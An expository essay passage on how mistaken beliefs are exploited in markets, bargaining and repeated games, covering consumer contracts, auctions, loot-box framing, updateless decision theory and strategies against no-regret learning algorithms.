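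More generally, let b be the number of times the buyer expects to pay some charge, and s the number of times the seller expects the buyer to pay it. If the seller raises the charge by a dollar, the basic price has to fall by b dollars for the buyer to still accept the deal, but the charge brings in another s dollars. On balance, the seller expects to gain s − b dollars. The seller therefore profits by raising charges that buyers underestimate and cutting charges that they overestimate.

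A buyer who knows the seller is better informed can use this formula to infer the seller's beliefs from the contract. A low price with a high repair charge suggests that the seller expects more repairs than the buyer does. Wenner (2018), in *Do sellers exploit biased beliefs of buyers?*, proves that this kind of exploitation is possible only if buyers are unaware of their bias. Buyers who know they may be biased can infer their mistake from the contract the seller chooses.

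Wenner then tested this in laboratory markets where buyers had biased beliefs about a product and sellers could choose pricing structures designed to exploit them. When sellers could only make take-it-or-leave-it offers, the buyers anticipated and prevented exploitation. When the two sides negotiated the contract, sellers made higher profits than they did from buyers with unbiased beliefs. Wenner argues that negotiation made the sellers' incentives harder to read. A single offer comes entirely from the seller, but a repair charge reached after several rounds of haggling could look like a concession.

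In DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym study, members mostly chose a contract from a posted menu, and the clubs still profited from their mistakes. Members who paid the flat monthly fee of over $70 averaged 4.3 visits a month, so they paid at least $27 a month more than they would have for passes at $10 a visit. They would have needed at least eight visits a month for the flat fee to save them money.

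The formula shows why a club would want to sell this contract. Suppose a member values each visit at $10, expects to come nine times a month and actually comes four times. Cutting the charge per visit by a dollar lets the club raise the monthly fee by $9, and it loses only $4 in charges. The club collects $40 a month if it charges $10 a visit and no monthly fee, but it can collect up to $90 if it charges only a monthly fee. If credit card customers underestimate how often they will pay late, the card company will instead prefer a low annual fee and a high late charge.

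Gym members could have made the same inference as Wenner's buyers. But a club might also charge a flat fee for innocent reasons, such as to avoid having to charge for each visit. The club also offers everyone the same menu, so a new member can infer from it at most that other members overestimate how often they will come. Most people can believe this and still think that they will be different.

### How auctions find the most mistaken buyers

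A seller who doesn't know which buyers are mistaken can still profit from them by holding an auction. Malmendier and Szeidl (2020), in *Fishing for fools*, studied eBay auctions of a board game that was also for sale on the site at a fixed price. Only 17 percent of bidders ever bid more than the fixed price, but 43 percent of the auctions ended above it.

Auctions select the highest bidders, who are often the ones who overestimate what they are buying. The price is roughly the second-highest bid, so two overbidders are enough to push it too high. If there are eight bidders and each has a 17 percent chance of overbidding, at least two will overbid in 41 percent of auctions. At least one will overbid in 77 percent, and in those auctions an overbidder wins. Malmendier and Szeidl's calibration implies that a mistaken bidder wins about 73 percent of the time, over four times such bidders' share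 of the population.

A few mistaken buyers matter much less with a posted price than in an auction. Suppose 17 percent of buyers would pay $110 for the game, the rest would pay $100, and eight buyers are drawn at random. A seller who asks $110 has a 77 percent chance of a sale and makes about $85 on average, so asking $100 is better because a sale is certain. An auction would bring in about $104 on average. Asking $110 becomes worthwhile only if more than about 26 percent of buyers overvalue the game. Malmendier and Szeidl conclude that sellers will sometimes choose auctions even when a fixed price would be cheaper to run, and will pay to attract more bidders, because each extra bidder raises the chance of finding two who overvalue the item.

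Bidders have a version of the same defence, since winning is evidence that the other bidders thought the item was worth less. The eBay bidders didn't need to reason so carefully, because they could have looked at the fixed-price listing. Malmendier and Szeidl also cite a study in which people bid above face value for Amazon gift cards.

### Sellers who create the mistake

Sellers of loot boxes, packs of random items sold in video games, often give buyers a distorted view of the odds. Some state only the combined chance of winning any prize in a broad class, and some announce other players' rare wins but not their ordinary results. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) tested both practices in an online experiment with 401 sellers and 401 buyers.

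Each lottery had a 1 percent chance of a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins, a 9 to 49 percent chance of 10 coins, and otherwise paid nothing. On average the lotteries were worth about 4.3 coins. Depending on their group, sellers could hide the jackpot's odds by stating only the combined chance of winning either prize, display the five best results from 400 random draws, or do both. Buyers then guessed how often in 100 tries they would win the jackpot and stated the most they would pay.

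| How the seller presented the lottery | Buyers' average guess at jackpots in 100 tries | Average value implied by those guesses, in coins | Most that buyers would pay on average, in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odds shown | 4.9 | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| All odds shown, with the five best draws | 9.4 | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Jackpot odds hidden | 18.6 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| Jackpot odds hidden, with the five best draws | 21.2 | 30.8 | 23.1 |

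The buyers in the first two rows could see that the chance was 1 percent. Even so, the best draws doubled their average guess, although the instructions explained how the experimenters had selected those draws. The draws had a weaker effect on what buyers would pay, and that effect might be due to random variation. Hiding the odds had a clearer effect. Once Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues controlled for buyers' guesses, the presentation no longer made a significant difference to what buyers would pay, which suggests that it worked by changing their beliefs. However, buyers had no financial incentive to guess accurately.

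Sellers who could use only one of these methods did so a little under 80 percent of the time, and those who could use both used at least one 91 percent of the time. It is less clear how much they gained. Average asking prices ranged from 24 coins in the group with no choice of presentation to 38 in the group with both methods. Even the lowest average was more than the average buyer would pay under any presentation, so many of these sellers must have asked too much to make a sale.

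These buyers had to state the most they would pay before they saw the seller's price, so they couldn't learn from it as someone considering a take-it-or-leave-it offer could. They could still have learned from the presentation. The economist Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that buyers should treat silence about quality as bad news, because a seller with something good to report would report it. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues point out that buyers in other experiments often fail to do this, even when participants take turns as buyers and sellers.

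The results may carry over to real purchases, since buyers who offered more in the experiment were more likely to say they had spent more on loot boxes than they planned. China requires game publishers to disclose the odds, and Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues prefer such rules to a ban. Disclosure would probably help, but buyers who saw all the odds still offered about three times what the lotteries were worth.

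### Betting against a hidden prior

Eliaz and Spiegler (2009), in *Bargaining over bets*, ask how much two people can gain by betting when each has a private prior. They assume that neither would change their mind on learning the other's prior, so neither can protect themselves by treating an offer as evidence. If both are risk-neutral, they would like to bet unlimited amounts, but their bets are limited because at least one of them can influence the result.

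In one example, two people work on a project that succeeds only if both make an effort. Both are willing to work if conditions are good, and neither is if conditions are bad. They disagree beforehand about how likely good conditions are, but nobody could prove afterwards what the conditions were, so they bet on whether the project succeeds. The person who bets against it could win by doing nothing. If abandoning the project in good conditions would cost this person $100, the bet can't pay them over $100 more for failure than for success, or they would abandon it.

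Suppose the optimist gives good conditions a probability of 0.8, and the pessimist gives them 0.5. If they bet with $100 at stake, their expected gains total $30, which is the difference between their priors (0.3) times the stakes. They could split this equally by agreeing that the optimist wins $35 if they finish the project and loses $65 if they don't, so that each expects to gain $15. If the pessimist is right about the odds, the optimist loses $15 to the pessimist on average.

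A pessimist who knew the optimist's prior could take nearly all of the $30 by offering a bet in which the optimist wins slightly over $20 or loses slightly under $80. If the prior is hidden but equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the pessimist can make only one offer, the best offer has the other person winning $25 or losing $75. Only people who are more than 75 percent confident will accept it, so the pessimist expects to gain $6.25, compared with $12.50 if priors were visible. People who are between 50 and 75 percent confident are also too optimistic by the pessimist's odds, but they turn the bet down because they expect to lose money on it.

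A better-designed procedure could improve on a single offer. Eliaz and Spiegler show that, when betting doesn't change how people act on the project, arranging every worthwhile bet is equivalent to the known economic problem of breaking up a partnership so that the partner who values the business most ends up owning it. This is easiest when the partners have similar shares, because neither knows whether they will be buying or selling, so neither can safely exaggerate or understate what the business is worth. Similarly, if both people would lose similar amounts by sabotaging the project, either might end up on either side of the bet. If one of them would lose nothing by sabotaging it, nobody would let that person bet against it. Both would then know their sides in advance and could hold out for better terms, so some bets that both wanted would not happen.

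### Whether a trade both sides want is exploitation

The optimist and the pessimist both want the bet, but their agreement is another case of what Mongin called spurious unanimity. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) contrasts such bets with a swap between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas, where neither is mistaken.

They propose a stricter test than mutual consent. A trade passes if everyone it affects prefers it and there is at least one belief they could all share and still prefer the trade. Nobody has to actually hold that belief.

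The test rules out a bet on the price of oil between two risk-neutral people who have a dollar each. One thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and the other thinks the chance is 1/3, so both are happy to bet their dollars on it. But if they agreed on any probability p, one would expect to gain 2p − 1 dollars and the other 1 − 2p. These add up to zero, so no shared belief makes both want the bet.

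A founder and an investor can disagree even more about a start-up's chances and still make a deal that doesn't depend on their disagreement. Suppose the founder is 90 percent sure of success but can't afford to risk $1 million on a company that would make a $10 million profit if it succeeded. An investor who thinks the chance is only 30 percent puts up the money in return for half the profit. The investor gains on average if the probability of success is above 1/6, and the founder gains if it is above zero, so both would still want the deal if they agreed on 50 percent.

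In the gym example, the result of the test depends on the alternative. A flat fee of $70 passes when compared with no membership, because if the member and the club both expected nine visits worth $10 each, the member would gain $20 and the club would gain a customer. It fails when compared with paying $10 a visit, unless the flat fee motivates the member to come more often. Whatever the member saves by choosing the flat fee, the club loses, so no shared belief about the number of visits makes both prefer it. This distinction seems right, because selling someone a gym membership is not exploitative in itself, and the club exploits the member's mistake through its choice of contract.

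Gilboa and colleagues also mention a stricter rule, which they credit to Gayer: a trade passes only if each party's actual belief implies that everyone gains. The start-up investment still passes. The flat fee fails even when compared with having no membership, because by the club's estimate of four visits, the member pays $70 for something worth $40. Gilboa and colleagues prefer their own test partly because it doesn't require finding out what the parties really believe. A regulator could, however, get a fair idea of what the club believes from its attendance records.

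## Bargainers who misjudge the other side

A mistaken belief can earn a bargainer money, because the other side has to make an offer that the bargainer will accept. It can also lose money, as it usually does for a buyer who overrates a product. The result depends on the direction of the error and on how much the other side knows about it.

### Splitting a shrinking dollar

Suppose Dana and Eric can split $1 today. If they don't agree, one of them, drawn at random, takes 90 cents tomorrow and the other gets nothing. Each has a 0.5 chance of being drawn. Eric knows this, and he makes today's only offer. Both are risk-neutral, so Dana accepts any offer that at least matches what she expects from waiting. If Eric knows what she believes, the results are:

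| Dana's belief about her chance | What happens | Dana's average result | Eric's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | She accepts 18 cents | 18 cents | 82 cents |
| 0.5 (correct) | She accepts 45 cents | 45 cents | 55 cents |
| 0.6 | She accepts 54 cents | 54 cents | 46 cents |
| 0.8 | They wait for the draw | 45 cents | 45 cents |

Dana loses 27 cents if she is pessimistic and gains 9 if she is mildly optimistic. If her belief is 0.8, she wants at least 72 cents, and Eric would rather wait. The delay wastes 10 cents, all from Eric's share. If Dana were making the offer, she would bear the loss, because she would pass up a deal that gave her 55 cents.

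If both bargainers put the probability at 0.8, each expects 72 cents from waiting. No split of a dollar gives them both that much, so they wait and waste 10 cents between them.

Dana's mistake matters only if Eric takes it into account. If he assumes her beliefs are correct, he offers 45 cents. If she is pessimistic, she accepts and loses nothing. If she believes the probability is 0.6, she refuses and still gets 45 cents on average from the draw.

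If Eric is unsure what she believes, he has more reason to make a low offer in case she is pessimistic than a high one in case she is optimistic. He should offer 54 cents instead of 45 only if he is more than 90 percent sure that she believes 0.6 rather than 0.5. He should offer 18 cents if he thinks there is more than a 27 percent chance that she believes 0.2, because he gains 27 cents if she accepts and loses only 10 if she refuses.

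Dana can't convince him that she is optimistic just by saying so, because she would want to say it whatever she believed. Yildiz's *Bargaining without a Common Prior* assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs. Yildiz notes that if they didn't, they would try to build a reputation for optimism, since each player's payoff rises with their own optimism, and that this would probably cause delays.

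### When both sides are too hopeful

Economists have long used optimism on both sides to explain strikes and lawsuits. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) reviews this work. Suppose a plaintiff thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning $100,000 in court, the defendant thinks the chance is 40 percent, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. The plaintiff won't settle for less than $60,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $50,000, so they go to trial and spend $20,000 between them. Settlement fails whenever the gap between their probabilities is larger than their combined costs divided by the award, which here is 20 percentage points. Much of the money goes to lawyers, who profit from the disagreement without betting against either client.

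The argument that more optimism always means more delay relies on there being only one more round, as Yildiz shows. In his model, one player is chosen at random each day to make an offer, and the players may be too optimistic about their chances of being chosen.

Suppose the dollar loses 10 percent of its value each day, and Dana and Eric each always believe they have a 0.8 chance of being chosen to make the next offer. On the last day, whoever is chosen can take everything, because the other would get nothing by refusing. The day before, each expects 72 cents from waiting, so they can't agree, because two such shares add up to more than a dollar. Two days before the end, they know they won't agree the next day either, so waiting is worth 90 percent of 72 cents, or about 65. It is worth 58 cents three days before the end, 52 cents four days before and 47 cents five days before. Two shares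 of 47 cents add up to less than a dollar, so with five days left they agree at once, and the one making the offer keeps about 53 cents.

With more than five days left, they also agree immediately. Both still expect to be chosen the next day, but being chosen is now worth only a few cents. Yildiz proves that, in this model, players who will remain optimistic for long enough always agree at once. The theorem assumes that they don't change their beliefs much as they bargain, and it doesn't cover every kind of optimism about outside options, such as a better deal with someone else.

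The delay returns when a deadline is near. With four days left, Dana and Eric wait until the last day and lose 34 percent of the dollar. According to Yildiz's review, very optimistic players who wait for a deadline can lose about half of what they are dividing.

Players who expect to learn may also delay. Someone optimistic about their bargaining position also expects new evidence to prove them right, so each side waits for the other to be persuaded. Yildiz uses this to explain delay without assuming private information. The players settle once they are learning too slowly to justify waiting, and by then they may have lost about 17 percent of the total. A stubborn optimist may therefore cause less waste than one the other side hopes to convince.

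### Whether profitable mistakes survive

If some mistakes earn people money, those mistakes might spread. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) studies populations in which people with different models of the world meet to play a game, and the models whose holders earn more become more common.

In one of their examples, two firms each decide how much to produce, and the profit on each unit is 120 minus the firms' total output. If both firms understand this, each produces 40 units and earns 1,600. But if one firm believes that an extra unit lowers the price by only half as much as it really does, that firm produces 60. Its rival knows this and does best by producing 30, so the profit per unit falls to 30. The mistaken firm earns 1,800 and its rival earns 900.

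More data will not correct the mistake, because the firm believes that profit per unit is 75 minus half of total output, which also gives 30 when output is 90. It has offset one error with another by concluding that demand is weaker than it is.

A well-informed firm would also choose an output of 60 if it could commit before its rival decided. The mistake therefore has the same effect as a commitment, though the firm doesn't know it. The most a player can earn by committing in this way is called the Stackelberg value, which here is 1,800.

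Both the direction and the size of the error matter. A firm that thinks an extra unit lowers the price by twice as much as it really does produces only 24 units and earns 1,152. A firm that underestimates the effect by more than a factor of four also earns less than 1,600, because it produces far too much.

The rival also has to know what kind of firm it is facing. If rivals can't tell, every firm faces the same mix of opponents, and a firm with correct beliefs already makes the best response to that mix. He and Libgober show that a mistaken firm then can't earn more than a correct one. Mistakes also bring no advantage in decisions that involve no other player.

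A mistake can spread even if it makes everyone poorer. The model's equations imply that if all firms underestimate the price effect by half, each produces 48 units and earns 1,152. A firm with correct beliefs would earn only 1,024 among them, because its rivals would respond to its lower output by producing more.

For someone who plays several different games, a wrong belief may help only if it adapts to the game. In another of He and Libgober's examples, players face two equally likely games, and those with correct beliefs earn 0.35 on average. No fixed wrong belief reliably does better, because a commitment that helps in one game hurts in the other. A player who wrongly thinks the outcome depends only on their own action, but learns from experience which game they are in, earns 0.40.

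He and Libgober also consider people who misjudge how their opponents behave. Two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop, for up to ten turns. Each decision to continue adds 1 to the total payoff, but a player who continues just before the other stops ends up 2 worse off than if they had stopped first. Players who understand each other stop immediately and get nothing, because each knows the other would stop a turn earlier. Some players instead assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at every turn, so they keep going almost to the end.

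When a player with correct beliefs meets a mistaken one, the first earns 5.5 on average and the second earns 3. Even so, mistaken players don't die out, because they earn 4.5 with each other, while players with correct beliefs earn nothing among themselves. The two groups do equally well when 75 percent of people are mistaken. The result depends on a game where cooperation makes both sides richer. In a version where a player gets nothing whenever the other one stops, the mistaken players always earn less.

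Studies of bargaining find similar limits. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, show that a bias towards toughness can raise a bargainer's real earnings if the opponent can see it. For one class of bargaining procedures, the population evolves to be moderately tough. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) finds that in games with take-it-or-leave-it offers, people committed to refusing low offers disappear unless the proposer can see this commitment. In a two-stage game where both sides make demands, tough behaviour survives and can waste almost everything there is to divide.

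### Agents that keep to an earlier plan

An agent can also commit itself on purpose. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best from its prior, even after evidence arrives. The plan can specify different actions for different observations, so the agent still reacts to what it sees. But it judges each reaction by how well the whole plan would do across all the possibilities in its prior, including those it now knows to be false.

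Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. One driver, Alice, moves second, but her opponent can predict perfectly how she will respond to either move. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash.

An ordinary agent that saw the opponent dare would swerve, because −1 is better than −10. The opponent would predict this and dare. If Alice is updateless, she compares whole plans. If she plans to dare whatever happens, the opponent predicts this and swerves, so she gets 0.

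Suppose there are also "crazy" opponents, who dare whatever Alice plans to do. They need not be irrational, since an idea of fairness might have led them to commit earlier. If Alice gives probability p to facing one, she expects to earn −10p by always daring. A plan to swerve if the opponent dares earns her −1, because both kinds of opponent will then dare. So she should plan to always dare unless p is above 1/10.

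Alice can lose more if she misjudges p, the share of opponents who are crazy. If she believes it is 5 percent when it is 30, she dares and loses 3 on average, instead of the 1 she would lose by swerving. If she believes it is 30 percent when it is 5, she swerves and loses 1, instead of the 0.5 she would lose on average by daring, and ordinary opponents benefit.

### An opponent Alice never thought of

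Now suppose that Alice has never conceived of a crazy opponent. She plans to dare and is certain that her opponent will swerve. When he dares instead, it occurs to her for the first time that some people might dare whatever she does. This is a case of awareness growth, so she can't use Bayes' rule to work out what probability to give the new possibility.

Macé and colleagues compare three ways for an updateless agent to respond:

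- A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its plan.
- An open-minded agent of the kind they prefer asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of everything it is now aware of. It then follows the plan that is best from that prior. They call this policy ex-ante optimal, meaning best as judged beforehand.
- An "unexploitable" open-minded agent does the same, unless changing its plan would let someone profit from having made it aware. In that case it keeps to a plan that it found acceptable before.

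Suppose one opponent in five is crazy, and that Alice would choose this as her revised prior.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded, ex-ante optimal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −2 |

The ex-ante optimal policy still differs from ordinary updating. If Alice's revised prior put only a 5 percent chance on her opponent being crazy, she would dare even with the other car coming towards her, because planning to do so is better on average.

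At one in five, however, a normal opponent can exploit her without lying or even speaking to her. He predicts that if he dares, she will think of crazy opponents and swerve. So he dares and she gets −1, whereas he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

No policy can avoid this exploitation and also be ex-ante optimal here. When Alice sees her opponent dare, she can't tell whether he is normal or crazy. She has to be willing to dare at that point to deter normal opponents, but she has to swerve to do best on average. Macé and colleagues choose the better average and accept that she will sometimes be exploited. That seems right in this example, since giving way to normal opponents lowers her average payoff by 0.8, while avoiding crashes with crazy ones raises it by 1.8.

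The argument depends on Alice's revised prior being reasonable. One simple rule would give normal and crazy opponents equal probability, so she would swerve. If only one opponent in 100 were in fact crazy, she would lose 1 each time instead of an average of 0.1. A popular principle called reverse Bayesianism doesn't solve this problem. It keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same, but doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get.

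Anyone might now be able to push Alice around by behaving strangely or making threats, so that she thinks of frightening possibilities. This may leave her no worse off than if she had thought of crazy opponents from the start, because she would then have planned to swerve, and normal opponents would have taken advantage of that too. But this holds only if the opponent's behaviour doesn't affect how much probability she gives the new possibility. People often overestimate a danger that someone has just brought to their attention, and an agent that did so would give its opponents a reason to act crazy.

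### Racing to commit

In Chicken, the first driver to visibly throw away the steering wheel wins. Bargainers who can make binding commitments therefore have a reason to make them early, before they have thought much about what could go wrong. Macé and colleagues worry that a race to commit first could lead early advanced AI systems to make commitments while important possibilities are still missing from their priors.

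Two sides may also commit at almost the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may commit before finding out that their demands are incompatible.

Each side could promise to back down if the demands clash. But the other side could exploit that promise by demanding more, so both may prefer to commit unconditionally. Alice has the same problem, since her willingness to reconsider protects her from disaster but gives her opponent a reason to press her.

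The Center's preferred remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, they could keep their original demands but agree in advance on a less destructive way to fight if those demands clash. They wouldn't have to agree on what is fair. One problem is that each party might demand more if it expected a clash to do less damage. The Center is still working out when parties would adopt such schemes.

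### Paying for a coin that landed long ago

Alice's commitment influences an opponent she actually meets, but an updateless agent will also make sacrifices for possibilities that never happened. In the counterfactual mugging thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails.

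Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth $4,950 on average. After the coin lands tails, paying gains you nothing, so an ordinary agent refuses, while an updateless agent still pays.

If the predictor returns every week with the same offer about the same toss, the calculation from the prior never changes, so the updateless agent keeps paying for as long as the predictor asks. After two years, it will have paid over $10,000.

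If the coin was fair, the agent followed a good plan and was unlucky. It can also protect itself against some kinds of fraud. If its prior allowed for a coin with two tails, its plan can include refusing to pay if it finds out that the coin had two tails. In this sense an updateless agent does learn, since it responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted.

An updateless agent can still be exploited if its prior gave too much weight to a far-fetched possibility. Suppose its prior gave a 2 percent chance to a world in which a hidden benefactor pays it $10,000 for every $100 that it would have handed to a stranger in the ordinary world. The agent has since become certain that it lives in the ordinary world, and now thinks 2 percent was far too high. An ordinary Bayesian would ignore the benefactor from then on. The updateless agent still compares 2 percent of $10,000, which is $200,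 with 98 percent of $100, which is $98, and pays. A stranger who knows this can come back for another $100 every day.

A coin bettor whose prior gave the truth some weight limited its losses by learning from the tosses. The updateless agent learns the truth just as quickly, but this doesn't protect it, because it keeps choosing its actions by the weights in its original prior.

An agent that starts out knowing very little needs a broad prior to learn, though a sensible prior might give such benefactors almost no weight. A broad prior includes many strange worlds, some with very large rewards. There is no reason to expect the worlds that reward a certain kind of behaviour to cancel exactly with those that punish it, even if each has a counterpart.

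Defenders of open-minded updatelessness conclude that the agent should be willing to replace its prior. They point out that in thought experiments like the mugging, the agent's prior is assumed to be right, whereas a real agent's prior is a first guess. An agent can doubt its prior even if it has nothing better to judge it by. People can expect their later opinions to be better than their present ones without knowing what those opinions will be, just as they can trust someone who is better informed. Or suppose you were programming an updateless machine and couldn't decide between two priors, one of which would lead to disaster. You would want the machine to find out which one was right rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two.

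One way to build this in is to let the agent take evidence into account after a delay. With a delay of a year, the agent would pay the predictor for 52 weeks, or $5,200, and then stop. It would still pay when asked about a new coin, so it would keep much of the benefit of being updateless. The stranger could exploit its belief in a benefactor for only a year after the evidence came in.

Another proposal is to treat the agent's possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500, and the predictor will ask for payment five times over the same coin flip. An agent that maximises average wealth pays every time and has nothing left if the coin landed tails. If it instead maximises the product of its wealth after heads and its wealth after tails, as in a standard model of bargaining, it pays twice. It then has $300 after tails and would have had $20,500 after heads.

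Sceptics doubt that any general rule can tell an agent when it is safe to update. An agent that stops paying after a year also gives up $10,000 a week from then on if the coin lands heads. Someone could also punish agents for revising their priors, just as the predictor punishes them for refusing to pay. In any single decision, an agent either acts on a piece of information or ignores it, so it must give up either the benefit of the information or the benefit of the commitment.

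The defenders reply that an agent facing many such decisions can get some of each benefit by updating in some and not in others. The sceptics accept this but think it only spreads the losses across the decisions. They would rather study which kinds of information are safe to use in the situations agents are likely to face.

An agent that suspects its prior is badly wrong has good reason to set a time limit on its commitments, even though the sceptics are probably right that no rule works for every prior and every opponent. The agent gives up any benefits a commitment would have brought after the limit, but without a limit a single mistake in the prior can lose it money forever. The right length depends on how much the agent trusts its prior and how likely it is to meet someone who can predict what it will do.

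## A learner that treats its opponent as a fixed pattern

An agent that has made no commitment can still be predictable if others know how it learns. In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a simple learning rule for repeated games, which he called fictitious play. The learner counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, assumes the next choice will follow the same frequencies, and picks the action that does best against them.

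Fictitious play is Bayesian learning with the wrong assumption that the opponent doesn't react to what the learner does. Suppose the learner is certain that the opponent's choices are like tosses of one coin with an unknown bias, and starts out thinking that every bias is equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is the observed frequency with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail added. The players in Esponda and Pouzo's models make a similar mistake, since each believes that the environment is stable while the others are still learning.

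### Losing every round of matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Lena and Oscar each show heads or tails. Lena wins $1 if the coins match, and Oscar wins $1 if they differ. Lena uses the formula above and shows heads when she thinks the two sides are equally likely. Oscar knows this, so he works out what she will show and shows the opposite.

| Round | Oscar's heads so far | Lena's probability that he shows heads | Lena shows | Oscar shows |
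|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | Tails | Heads |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | Tails | Heads |

The pattern continues, and after 100 rounds Oscar has $100 and Lena has nothing. She is right that he shows heads half the time. Under her model, the chance of losing 100 rounds in a row is less than one in 10³⁰. But she never doubts the model, because her prior assigns zero probability to every alternative.

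A better prior alone would not protect her. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, point out that an opponent who can simulate a deterministic learner (one that always makes the same choice after the same history) wins every round of this game. If Lena learned to expect alternation, Oscar would predict that too. She can hold him to half the rounds only by choosing at random. Her wrong belief matters because it leads her to expect to win at least half the rounds anyway, which gives her no reason to randomize.

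### What an opponent can take from a learner

Fifty cents a round is also Oscar's Stackelberg value, the most he could earn by committing first to a strategy, which may be random. If he commits to showing heads with probability p, she shows whichever side he is more likely to show, so he wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and that is at most 1/2.

Always showing heads would have won Lena 50 of the 100 rounds, so her regret is $50. Fictitious play is therefore not a no-regret rule. Multiplicative weights is a common rule that is. It gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with what the action would have earned so far, so it favours actions with good records but still randomises when the records are close.

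In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that an opponent can earn close to the Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner. The opponent repeats its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a clear best response. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends this to learners with private information.

When one side's gain is the other's loss, a learner with low regret secures its own share, so the opponent can't get more than the Stackelberg value. The same limit holds in any game where the learner has only two actions. But Deng and colleagues found that when the learner has three actions, the opponent can sometimes get much more.

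### One switch halfway through

In a version of their example, Oscar chooses Top or Bottom, and Lena chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell gives Oscar's payoff and then Lena's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Oscar's Stackelberg value is 0. He wants to play Bottom while Lena plays Right, but if he commits to Bottom more than half the time, she prefers Middle. If he commits to it half the time or less, none of her choices gives him a positive average payoff.

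Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and Lena always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. This is fictitious play again, because the total an action would have earned is its average payoff against Oscar's observed frequencies, multiplied by the number of rounds played. Oscar plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Oscar plays | Lena plays | Left's total at the end | Middle's total | Right's total | Oscar earns |
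|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | Top | Left | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 501 to 550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| 551 to 1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Oscar averages 0.9 a round. Lena gains 50 in the first half, loses it over the next 50 rounds, and ends with 0. Her regret is also 0, since no single action would have earned her more.

Lena's belief is badly wrong throughout the second half. In round 551 she gives Oscar a 9 percent chance of playing Bottom, and even in the last round she gives it only 50 percent, although he has played nothing else for 499 rounds. If her prior had allowed for a change in Oscar's strategy, she would soon have moved to Middle, where she would have earned 1 a round and Oscar would have lost 2.

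Oscar can exploit multiplicative weights in the same way. It shifts between actions more gradually, which reduces his gain, but the reduction per round becomes negligible in a long game. The rule makes no assumption about how the opponent behaves, so the fault lies in the rule itself rather than in a belief. It guarantees only that no single action played throughout would have done much better, and that guarantee can be worth very little against an opponent who switches halfway. Deng and colleagues' result covers every "mean-based" rule, one that rarely picks an action whose total past payoff is well behind another's.

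### A buyer who keeps paying too much

A seller can use the same weakness. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) is motivated by companies that bid for online advertising space. It cites evidence that most bidders on the search engine Bing behave roughly like no-regret learners.

In their example, one buyer bids in a long series of auctions. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of them, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter, and the seller can't see which. For each value, the buyer keeps track of how well each bid has done. With a fixed price, the seller can make at most 25 cents per auction on average, or $300 over 1,200 auctions.

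Suppose instead that the seller gives the item to anyone who bids $1, free for the first 600 auctions and for the full $1 after that. When the item is worth 50 cents, the buyer gains 50 cents per auction in the free period and loses 50 cents per auction afterwards. Bidding $1 shows a net gain until the end, so the buyer keeps doing it. When the item is worth 25 cents, the buyer loses money three times as fast as it gained it, and stops bidding $1 after auction 800. The seller collects $200 from auctions 601 to 800 and another $200 from the rest, for a total of $400.

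The seller can take almost all of the $600 the items are worth to the buyer by offering several bids, each with its own free and expensive periods. The same design works for any distribution of values, so the seller only has to know how the buyer learns. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several buyers.

These schemes work only if the buyer tries bids above what the item is worth, which it has no reason to do in an ordinary auction. A buyer that never overbids loses less but can still be exploited. The seller can set a minimum bid of 50 cents for the first 400 auctions and 25 cents after that, and charge whatever the buyer bids. When the item is worth $1, the buyer keeps bidding 50 cents to the end because that bid has the better record, and the seller makes $350.

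Braverman and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop overpaying, because a run of high prices might have been temporary.

### An adviser who changes what the words mean

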